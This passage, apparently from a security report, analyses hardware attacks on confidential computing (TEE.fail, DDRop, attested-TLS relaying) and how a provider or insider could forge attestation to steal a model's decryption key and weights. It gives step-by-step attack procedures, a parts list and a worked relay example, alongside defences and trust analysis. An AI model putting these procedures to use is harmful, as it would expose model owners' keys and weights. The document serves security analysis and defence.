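The stolen key is one step above the attestation key in the chain of signatures from Intel's root certificate to a quote. An attacker with this key can create and certify an attestation key on any computer, then use it to sign quotes for SGX enclaves or TDX guests that do not exist. This works even if the quoting enclave is uncompromised, because the attacker doesn't use that enclave.

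Chuang and colleagues tested this on services that already relied on TDX. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, processes millions of dollars a month and uses TDX to keep the machine's operator from seeing users' transactions early. A malicious operator with forged quotes could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

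The researchers also attacked dstack, a tool for running containers inside TDX, and two programs built on it, one of which was a front end for a language model. Both programs passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran with no TEE protection. The researchers presented a genuine report from a protected GPU in a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU.

A provider could use this to obtain the key for the company's 140 GB model as follows:

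1. The company sends a nonce. The provider forwards it to a server with a properly protected GPU and gets back a genuine GPU report.
2. The provider generates a key pair on an ordinary computer. It computes the hash of the nonce, its own public key and the GPU report.
3. It puts this hash and the approved measurement in a forged TDX quote.
4. The company checks the processor's quote, the GPU's report and the hash. They are all consistent, so it encrypts the key for the weights with the provider's public key.

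The approved software, which would have checked that the report came from its own GPU, never runs. The provider can then load the weights into an unprotected GPU and read them there.

Chuang and colleagues then showed that protecting Intel's own enclaves better would not be enough. They recorded the memory traffic of a Secret Network node and recovered its private key directly from the application's enclave. They used this key to obtain the master key that all the nodes share, as researchers had done through ÆPIC Leak in 2022.

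Researchers extracted private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in an SEV-SNP guest on an AMD Zen 5 server. OpenSSL's signing code was constant-time and AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but neither prevents an attacker with an interposer from comparing ciphertexts on the memory bus.

TEE.fail endangers model weights mainly because it can obtain the key that decrypts them. The weights themselves are a poor target, as they were for the earlier ciphertext attacks. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

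### How DDRop makes writes disappear

TEE.fail could not change the contents of memory. The technique behind Battering RAM is impractical on DDR5 because the newer standard sends commands and addresses in a different format. *REFault* (2025) nevertheless showed that a low-cost board could alter DDR5 commands on their way to the module. The board was a tool for testing memory chips, and it blocked the refresh commands that keep the chips from losing their contents.

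DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, discards writes. Its interposer is a small board of switches that takes minutes to install and runs at full DDR5 speed, so the server does not slow down in a way that could reveal it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list parts for $159, at a batch size of ten and without counting labour or development:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Interposer board and stencil | $45 |
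| Electronic parts for the interposer | $30 |
| Controller board | $4 |
| Electronic parts for the controller | $40 |
| Microcontroller | $40 |

DDR5 modules check each command for transmission errors. If a check fails, the module discards the command and sends the processor an alert on a separate wire. DDRop causes an error in a write command and blocks the alert. The old data stays in memory, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

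In the program that allows five guesses at a password, the attacker could discard the write that changes the count from 0 to 1, and the program would then read the old 0. The attacker does not need to read or copy any ciphertext.

### Taking over TDX page tables

On TDX, this method can do much more than reset a counter. It can corrupt the secure page tables, which Intel's TDX module keeps in ordinary memory, encrypted with the trust domain's key. The attack uses a trust domain that the provider starts for the purpose:

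1. The attacker leaves suitable data in a page of memory, encrypted with that trust domain's key.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to turn this page into a new page table for the same trust domain.
3. The module writes empty entries to the page, but the interposer discards the writes.
4. The old data decrypt into page-table entries of the attacker's choice. The attacker's trust domain can now reach any physical address in the server.

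De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

The attacker's next options depend on the integrity mode. Under logical integrity, the default, the extra bit shows only that a block belongs to TDX, so it stays correct when the attacker's trust domain writes to a victim's memory. Because those writes use a different key, the victim's data turn into random-looking noise.

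Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of setting the debug bit, so noise is enough to turn on debugging, as in the Fabricked attack on AMD. The hypervisor then uses the debug function to copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restores the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation doesn't change. This exposes the company's weights as well as the key.

Cryptographic integrity stops this step, because a block written under the attacker's key almost certainly fails the tag check when the processor reads it for the victim.

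The attacker can still forge a measurement in either mode. Everything that belongs to the attacker's own trust domain, including the measurement, is encrypted with that domain's key, so the attacker can replace the measurement with that of the company's approved program and the tag remains valid. When the trust domain requests an attestation report, the TDX module reports the false measurement.

The stronger mode protects a guest that already holds its secrets, but not a company releasing a key to a new guest, because that guest may be the provider's own program with an approved measurement.

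Unlike TEE.fail, DDRop does not extract a signing key, so Intel has no stolen key to revoke, as with Fabricked on AMD.

### Why SEV-SNP suffers less

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for TDX.

This is probably because the two systems control memory differently. TDX relies on secure page tables, and once they contain a false entry, the attacker's trust domain can use it. Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor already controls the equivalent tables, so an attacker who controls the hypervisor gains nothing by taking them over. The processor checks every access against a separate table of page owners, which the attacker cannot fill by writing data in its own guest.

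DDRop is more limited against AMD's SEV-SNP, but it could still be harmful because it can make a guest read stale data. CacheWarp, which reversed a guest's writes in the processor's cache, showed that stale data can be enough to break into a virtual machine. Fabricked defeated SEV-SNP by discarding the initial entries in its table of page owners.

### What the original SGX engine would have stopped

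The first SGX processors had a memory engine that would have blocked the central step of all five attacks. It changed a block's version number with every write, so identical data produced different ciphertexts, and WireTap and TEE.fail could not have built a useful dictionary from them.

It would also have detected the replays in BadRAM and Battering RAM, because an old block would no longer have matched its version number. With DDRop, the processor would have advanced the counters, including the root on the chip, while the memory kept the old block. The next read would have failed the check, even if the interposer had also discarded the writes to the counters in memory.

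Such an engine would still have left addresses readable, which Lee and colleagues exploited in 2019. An alias would also have shown the host which blocks had changed, though not their contents.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel said that its memory encryption is not designed to stop attacks like WireTap and Battering RAM, and cited a 2021 paper in which it had said so. The encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against someone with physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to assign the attacks a CVE, the standard identifier for a security vulnerability. It later said that TEE.fail did not change this position.

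AMD likewise cites the technical paper on SEV-SNP, which lists physical attacks as out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and the provider's staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways to install an interposer:

- A technician, administrator or contractor with access to the server racks could do it.
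- Someone could plant it, or swap in a modified memory module, before the server reaches the datacentre.
- A government could compel the provider to give it access.

Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain services that let anyone join with a machine at home if its attestation is valid. These services use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. Schneier writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

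In a comment on Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs defended TEEs as valuable protection against malicious software on the same machine. He argued that a processor cannot protect a whole server against physical attack, and that doing so would take a tamper-resistant casing like that of an HSM.

The manufacturers are right that their technical papers excluded these attacks, but the exclusion is easier to justify for an attack that needs a laboratory than for one that needs a $50 board. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis counted basic physical attacks as in scope, so a customer who relied on it would have expected more protection than Intel and AMD were promising.

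### Checks at startup and stronger integrity

No software update can repair the underlying weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption engine works. The available defences therefore either detect some forms of tampering or make it harder to reach the machine.

Checking for memory aliases at startup stops BadRAM but not Battering RAM, which creates its aliases later. Repeating the check while the server runs might catch an alias that is active at that moment. It would not detect WireTap or TEE.fail, which alter nothing in memory, or DDRop, which creates no alias. A slower memory bus could reveal the second-hand equipment used for TEE.fail, but DDRop runs at normal speed.

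Intel recommends cryptographic integrity against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM. Intel lists this mode for fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which use DDR5. Battering RAM worked on third-generation servers with DDR4, so the recommendation does not help their owners. On newer servers the mode is worth requiring because it prevents DDRop from opening a running guest's memory. It does not stop TEE.fail, because the encryption remains deterministic and the attack works without altering anything that an integrity tag could protect.

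Soldering the memory to the main board would prevent an attacker from inserting an interposer into a slot. Commenters on Schneier's post object that an attacker could instead clip a device onto the chips' pins, and that attestation offers no good way to prove that a server has soldered memory.

### The cost of making ciphertexts vary

Software can avoid repeated ciphertexts by storing a changing value with the data. A press report that a reader quoted under Schneier's post describes one method, which puts a 64-bit counter with a random starting value next to every 64 bits of data, so that each 16-byte block the processor encrypts is half data and half counter. If the program advances the counter at each write, the same data no longer produce the same ciphertext.

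This doubles the space the data take up. A 32-byte key would need only 64 bytes. A 140 GB model would need 280 GB, but the weights do not need this treatment because they do not change. Finding every temporary value that could reveal a key is harder, as developers of constant-time code have found. The Hacker News reports that software defences of this kind are likely to be expensive.

The counter also does not provide freshness. If an attacker discards a write, the old counter stays in memory with the old data, and both decrypt correctly.

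To restore freshness, the processor must store some state that the attacker cannot change. The original SGX counter tree did this, but covering a large server's whole memory would require extra storage equal to more than a quarter of that memory and would slow down reads. A design could instead apply the tree only to the most sensitive structures. Page tables need roughly eight bytes for every 4 KB page, or about 0.2 percent of the memory they describe. Protecting them and the guests' control structures would block DDRop's attack on TDX with much less overhead, but the attacker could still replay a guest's ordinary data.

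Another approach is to secure the connection between the processor and the memory, which *SecDDR* (2022) proposed as a low-cost solution. If both ends counted the messages, as a confidential VM and an H100 do, the counts would no longer match after a discarded or repeated write. The memory chips would then need security circuits, and key owners would have to trust the chips' manufacturers. Both approaches require new hardware, so neither can help a company that rents a server today.

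### Locked premises

According to the Ethereum forum post, datacentre security is "the only thing standing between that briefcase and your attestation keys", where the briefcase is a portable TEE.fail kit. The post also argues that such an attack is hard to keep quiet because several people are likely to know about it. Someone has to obtain the equipment, take it past guards and biometric checks, install it on a running server and retrieve the data.

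This is less reassuring against DDRop, because the attacker needs only one brief visit to install the interposer and can do everything else through software. If someone installs it before delivery, it will get past the datacentre's guards inside the server.

Remote customers also need to know that their machine is in a guarded building. After TEE.fail, several blockchain services began checking a server's location or cloud provider. Others accept only processors on an approved list. Intel suggests that a platform's owner can use platform certificates during attestation to show which machines it controls.

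A list of approved processors would make a signing key stolen from any other processor useless, so a hobbyist with a second-hand server could no longer impersonate a machine in a large datacentre. But the list would not show what happened to an approved processor before it entered the datacentre. A key extracted before then would keep working until verifiers stopped accepting that processor's patch level. A new patch level would bring a new key, but anyone who could still reach the memory bus could extract that one too.

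## Who must be trusted when the provider runs the enclave

When the provider runs the enclave, a key owner still depends on it for some guarantees. The main defence against interposers is the datacentre's locks and guards, and the provider employs the guards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list other things the provider must guarantee, including that nobody has leaked the private key behind the attestation and that the hardware measures programs correctly. Vendors are less cautious when they present attestation as a substitute for trusting the provider. NVIDIA, for example, writes in its design for customers' sites that "Evidence verification and key release replace direct platform trust".

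Attestation makes it unnecessary to trust the provider only if five premises hold:

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Only genuine chips hold signing keys | Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak and TEE.fail extracted Intel's keys |
| The chip reports the true measurement | Fabricked and BreakFAST forged measurements on AMD, and DDRop did so on Intel TDX |
| The measured program leaks nothing | Bugs in approved programs |
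| The host cannot read the secret another way | Ciphertext patterns, the TDX migration flaw and edited KMS policies |
| The verifier is connected to the machine that produced the quote | Attacks that redirect attested connections |

No published software-only attack still breaks the first two premises on a fully patched server. However, SGAxe worked on fully patched machines for months, so the lack of such an attack today gives limited assurance. TEE.fail and DDRop break these premises through physical access, and no update fixes the underlying weakness.

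Relying on the program means trusting the people who wrote and audited it. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, runs containers inside confidential VMs. OSV's *GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h* (2025) describes how a malicious host could give Contrast a specially prepared encrypted disk. The program would open the disk and write secrets to it, encrypted under a key the attacker knew, while its measurement remained correct.

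### How an attested connection can end at the wrong machine

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. The server normally presents a certificate that states its name. Attested TLS adds a quote, or replaces the certificate with one, so the client can check which program is at the other end.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the attested TLS protocols they analysed did not verify the server's identity. An attacker can therefore divert a connection to any server that runs the same program in a TEE. This does little harm if that server's TEE is sound, but the attacker can choose one they have already broken, perhaps in their own workshop, so one compromised TEE anywhere could endanger every such connection.

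In a relay attack, the attacker passes on a genuine quote and poses as the TEE that produced it. To see how, it helps to follow the handshake that starts a TLS connection. Each side picks a private number and sends a public number computed from it. Both sides then calculate a shared secret, from which TLS derives the encryption keys. The server signs the handshake with a private key, and the quote attests to the matching public key.

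Suppose each party computes its public number by raising 5 to the power of its private number and taking the remainder after division by 23. The company's private number is 6, the TEE's is 15 and the dishonest host's is 3, so their public numbers are 8, 19 and 10. The host has also extracted the TEE's private signing key.

1. The company sends its public number, 8, and a nonce. The host opens its own connection to the TEE and sends its own public number, 10, with the company's nonce.
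2. The TEE returns its public number, 19, and a quote that contains a hash of the nonce and its public signing key.
3. The host sends the company the genuine quote but replaces the 19 with its own 10. It signs the handshake with the stolen key.
4. The company finds the quote, nonce and signature correct. It computes 10⁶, which leaves the remainder 6. The host computes 8³ and also gets 6, so it can read everything the company sends.

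The secret the TEE shares with the host is 10¹⁵, which leaves 5. The company cannot detect the difference because the quote depends on neither secret.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarise tests of seven ways to tie a quote to a connection during the handshake:

| What the quote contains | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
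| The client's TLS nonce | An earlier design of Meta's Private Processing |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | – |
| The early exporter, a value that TLS derives from the client's first message | – |
| The server's public key | – |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | – |
| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project and Meta's updated specification |
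| The attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key | A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards |

The analysis used ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on an abstract model of a protocol, and none of the seven methods prevented relaying. Anyone who watches the handshake can see the nonces and public keys. The early exporter does not help either, because in the type of handshake modelled, anyone who sees the client's first message can compute it.

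### How much the relay adds to a thief's powers

The attacker must first extract the TLS private key, which they might do through physical access, side channels or speculative-execution attacks, according to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A provider that can read this key from the company's TEE can usually read the key for the weights too, so it gains little from the relay.

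The flaw matters more if the TLS key leaks in another way. Sardar and colleagues point to a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. If a program inside a TEE used those numbers to generate its TLS key, an attacker might be able to guess the key without reading any memory. Copying or rolling back the program's random-number generator could have a similar effect.

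*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) argues that relayed traffic is safe as long as the handshake ends inside the approved TEE, because the TLS keys stay there. That is correct if the TEE keeps its keys secret. The disagreement is over whether a protocol should remain secure when one short-lived key leaks. It should if the overhead is modest, because researchers have often extracted keys from TEEs.

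Sardar and colleagues compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with 5.9 for Fabricked, and call attested TLS one of confidential computing's weakest links. These scores are a poor guide for a key owner. TEE.fail can expose a key directly, but it has no score because the manufacturers exclude physical attacks.

### Repairs and the systems still exposed

The usual fix is to request the quote after the handshake and include in it a value that depends on the shared secret. In the example, the TEE would include a value computed from 5, but the company would expect one computed from 6, so it would reject the quote even though the host has the signing key.

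Cocos AI, a platform for running AI programs in confidential VMs, adopted this method in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, give the formula as follows:

binding = hash(public key, exported value)

TLS computes the exported value from the connection's secrets and the client's nonce.

By September 2026, the affected systems stood as follows:

| System | Response |
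|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Repaired in version 0.9.0 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Archived on July 22 |
| IETF draft on attested TLS | Withdrawn by its authors on July 23 |
| Contrast | Advisory published on July 29, but still vulnerable according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake on September 4 |
| Meta's Private Processing, used for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable according to Sardar and colleagues |

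CVE-2026-33697 covers only Cocos AI, although SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also links it to Meta and Contrast. In August, Cocos AI disclosed two more critical flaws. One could make its verifier accept an AMD report with an empty free field, so nothing tied the report to the connection.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different fix that needs no changes to the application. The quote contains a hash of the server's public number for the current connection. In the example, the hash would cover 19, and the company would notice that it had received 10. If the host sent 19 instead, it could not compute the shared secret without the TEE's private number.

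These repairs stop relay attacks, but the company cannot determine from them which TEE it has reached. A broken TEE elsewhere can still produce a quote for its own connection.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), an executive at Anjuna recommends checking the attestation quote first, then releasing a secret to the TEE and using that secret to open the connection. Anjuna sells software that works this way. Van Lare argues that this makes diversion impossible because an impostor never receives the secret. This holds for an impostor that fails attestation, but a genuine TEE in an attacker's physical possession would pass and receive the secret.

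### Weights rented onto a large cloud

Suppose the company runs its 140 GB model on a TDX server with an NVIDIA GPU in a large cloud. It keeps the KMS on its own premises and stores the encrypted weights with the provider. These parties could betray it:

| Party | What it could do alone | Whose help it would need |
|---|---|---|
| The provider as an organisation | Steal the key and the weights through a physical attack | Nobody's |
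| A technician with access to the racks | Install an interposer | Someone who controls the host's software |
| An administrator of the host's software | Exploit an unpatched flaw | A technician, or a supplier who planted an interposer |
| Intel | Forge a quote and obtain the key | Someone with the encrypted weights |
| NVIDIA | Write GPU firmware that exposes the weights | Someone on the host to collect them |
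| The company's KMS administrator | Release the key to the wrong program | Someone with the encrypted weights |

A TEE on a patched server stops a single administrator from copying the weights with ordinary tools. The known attacks on such a server require both physical access and control of the host's software. A provider can give these powers to different people, so that those who maintain the hypervisor never enter the server hall. The company has to trust the provider to maintain this separation, because an attestation quote contains no information about staff.

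The same separation limits tampering in the supply chain, because someone who plants an interposer before delivery can't use it without also controlling the host's software.

A flaw in the attestation software may give an insider a simpler route. Constellation, another Edgeless Systems product, groups confidential VMs into a cluster. GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023) describes a bug that let an insider at the cloud provider intercept a new machine's setup and add a machine under their own control. Edgeless Systems fixed it in version 2.5.2.

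The company should also check who signs the evidence. Sardar (2025) asked who owns the seed for the main key of the virtual TPM in Microsoft's confidential VMs, and who signs that key. If the provider controls that key, a company that relies on the virtual TPM's measurements trusts the provider to report them honestly.

### Weights installed at a customer

A hospital that runs a vendor's model in its own server room can betray the vendor without an accomplice. It controls the room and the host's software, has unlimited time, and could buy an identical server to practise on. The parts for the DDRop attack cost very little compared with training a valuable model.

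NVIDIA's design requires trusting the platform's operator only to keep the system available and run approved software, not with keys or readable weights. But the design does not cover physical attacks or side channels. An operator that is also the customer has the best access for these attacks and a reason to carry them out.

The key-release authority could also betray the vendor by approving a program that prints the key, but it would need to get the encrypted weights from the hospital or someone else. An outside maintenance firm might have enough access to steal the model without the hospital's knowledge.

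The vendor would probably not notice a theft, because neither DDRop's attack on a running guest nor its forged measurements would show in an attestation quote.

A TEE is still useful because it stops a curious administrator and anyone who steals the disks, but it is weak protection against a hospital that decides to copy the model. A vendor that could not tolerate a copy should keep the model in its own datacentre and have the hospital send requests there, although the hospital might then need permission to send patient data outside.

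### A provider that designs its own hardware

AWS designs, runs and vouches for its Nitro Enclaves, so it can betray the key owner without anyone else's help. It could sign a false attestation document or install a hypervisor that reads the enclave's memory, and it wouldn't need a security flaw to do either. An ordinary AWS employee would still have to get past the company's internal controls.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS's service terms guarantee that AWS operators have no access. They add that outsiders find such controls hard to verify, and that a third party has checked Nitro's. AWS customers therefore have a contractual guarantee and an outside review, but no independent manufacturer whose signature AWS would have to forge.

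Google's TPU 8tx falls between Nitro and the earlier TDX server. AMD makes the processor and vouches for the confidential VM, but Google designs the TPU that holds the unencrypted weights. In its own datacentres, Google could probably betray the key owner without AMD's help by changing the TPU's firmware. Outsiders cannot tell whether AMD's part of the system would reveal such a change until Google publishes more of the design.

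A customer that installs the 8tx in its own building gains physical access, while Google keeps control of the TPU's design. The customer could attack the processor's memory without Google's help. Google would need the customer's help, or remote access to the site, to collect weights through altered firmware.

### When a government gives the order

Counting the parties who must collude can overstate the protection if one government has power over all of them. If a European company rents an Intel server from an American cloud, US authorities might try to compel both Intel and the provider. If the company used a European cloud instead, an order to the provider would have to come through another legal system, but US authorities might still try to compel Intel.

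A government could order the provider to hand over the encrypted weights, release a key from its own KMS or install an interposer. If ordered, the chip maker could do more, such as certify a false signing key or sign altered firmware. Whether an authority may demand this depends on the country's law, and an attestation quote would not reveal the demand.

TEEs still make such orders harder to carry out. The provider may have to attack its own server, which takes more people and gives it stronger grounds to object.

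Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) treats lasting dependence on technology suppliers as a threat in itself. In a press release that Silicon Saxony (2026) reprinted, the BSI defines "cyber dominance" as manufacturers' ability to have permanent access to their customers' systems and data. A chip maker that holds root keys and signs firmware updates is in this position.

When The Register asked about attested TLS, a BSI spokesperson said that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". Confidential computing does not remove dependence on other services, such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues cite the spokesperson's statement to support their findings, but it concerns dependence on suppliers and does not confirm that the relay attack works.

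In April 2026, the BSI published C3A, criteria for judging how much control a customer keeps over a cloud service. According to arc42's *C3A*, they cover law and jurisdiction, staff, suppliers and the service's ability to continue when outside support stops. The criteria are not binding in themselves, but the BSI's vice president expects them to become the benchmark for the federal administration (heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*).

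CISPE, a European cloud association, objects that C3A does not protect against US laws and increases dependence on large technology companies (heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*). Its members compete with those companies, but its point about jurisdiction also applies to TEEs, because encryption cannot change which courts have power over the provider or chip maker.

### Narrower trust or protection from the provider

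Supporters can reasonably describe a TEE as a joint product. The chip maker isolates the memory and vouches for the processor, while the provider installs patches and guards the building. On this view, the customer must still partly trust the provider, but an intruder in its network or an administrator with a laptop can no longer read everything.

Critics, including De Meulemeester and colleagues, reply that the same product is supposed to protect data from the provider itself. A customer who believes this may send secrets to a provider it would otherwise avoid, but the manufacturers exclude from their threat models the physical attacks that such a provider could carry out.

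The evidence supports the claim that a TEE narrows who must be trusted. A patched TEE gives substantial protection from the provider's software and from staff without physical access to the server, but it does not protect against a provider that decides to attack as an organisation.

### Known premises, audits and contracts

One remedy is to tie a quote to a guarded building or to the organisation that runs it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. If the company trusts that organisation to prevent physical attacks, this also defeats diversion and relaying. But when the provider runs the enclave, the company must then trust the provider, and the method gives it only a signed statement that the machine belongs to that provider.

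A list of approved processors raises the same problem. Participants in the IETF discussion asked how a verifier would obtain genuine processor numbers. In a cloud, the list would most likely come from the provider, and the provider could add a machine in its own laboratory to it.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) avoids such lists when two protected programs must run on the same machine. One encrypts a nonce with a key that depends on the hardware, and the other can decrypt it only if it is running on the same machine. This detects a quote that an attacker fetched from another server, but does not show where that machine is.

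Outside audits can find faults and make false claims riskier for a provider, but they can also miss important flaws. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina report in *TLS and TEEs* that Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing without finding the relay attack. They note that the review did not use formal methods like those that exposed it. An audit also covers a particular design and period, so it would not detect an interposer installed the following week.

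Contracts work best against a large, solvent provider that wants to keep its customers. The company that owns the model could require separate staff for hardware and software, prompt patches, notice of physical maintenance and the right to inspect. It could claim damages for a breach, but only if it discovered the breach, and damages would not get back a copied model. A contract also would not necessarily override a government order.

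### Why splitting a key does not split the weights

The company can divide a key into three shares so that any two recover it. For a small example, let the key be 7 and choose a random number, 3. Each share is 7 + 3 × its number, keeping the remainder after division by 11:

| Share | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

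Someone with only share 1 knows that the key plus the random number leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Every key from 0 to 10 fits some random number, so the share reveals nothing about the key. Someone who also has share 2 can subtract share 1 from it to get 2 − 10 = −8, then add 11 to get the random number, 3. The key is 10 − 3 = 7. Real schemes do the same with much larger numbers.

The company might keep one share in its own HSM, a second in an AMD TEE at one provider and the third in an Intel TEE at a different provider. While the key is stored this way, a thief who breaks one TEE learns nothing about it, and the company can still recover it if one share is lost.

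To run the model, however, the inference server must receive two shares, reconstruct the key and decrypt the weights. Anyone who can read its protected memory gets the key and the weights, no matter how carefully the company stored the shares. An attacker with a forged quote from that server could also persuade every key-share holder to release its share, because they would all be checking the same false evidence.

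Some signature schemes avoid this problem by having several machines each compute part of a signature without reconstructing the key. The equivalent for a language model is multi-party computation, which is still far too slow for most services.

Running complete copies of the model on several vendors' hardware would not help either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that blockchains can ensure correct execution by having many computers agree, but do not keep data confidential by default. Similarly, comparing three copies of the model could expose a false answer, but would give thieves three places to steal the weights from. Dividing the layers between two providers would leave each with only part of the model, but their servers would have to exchange intermediate results for every token.
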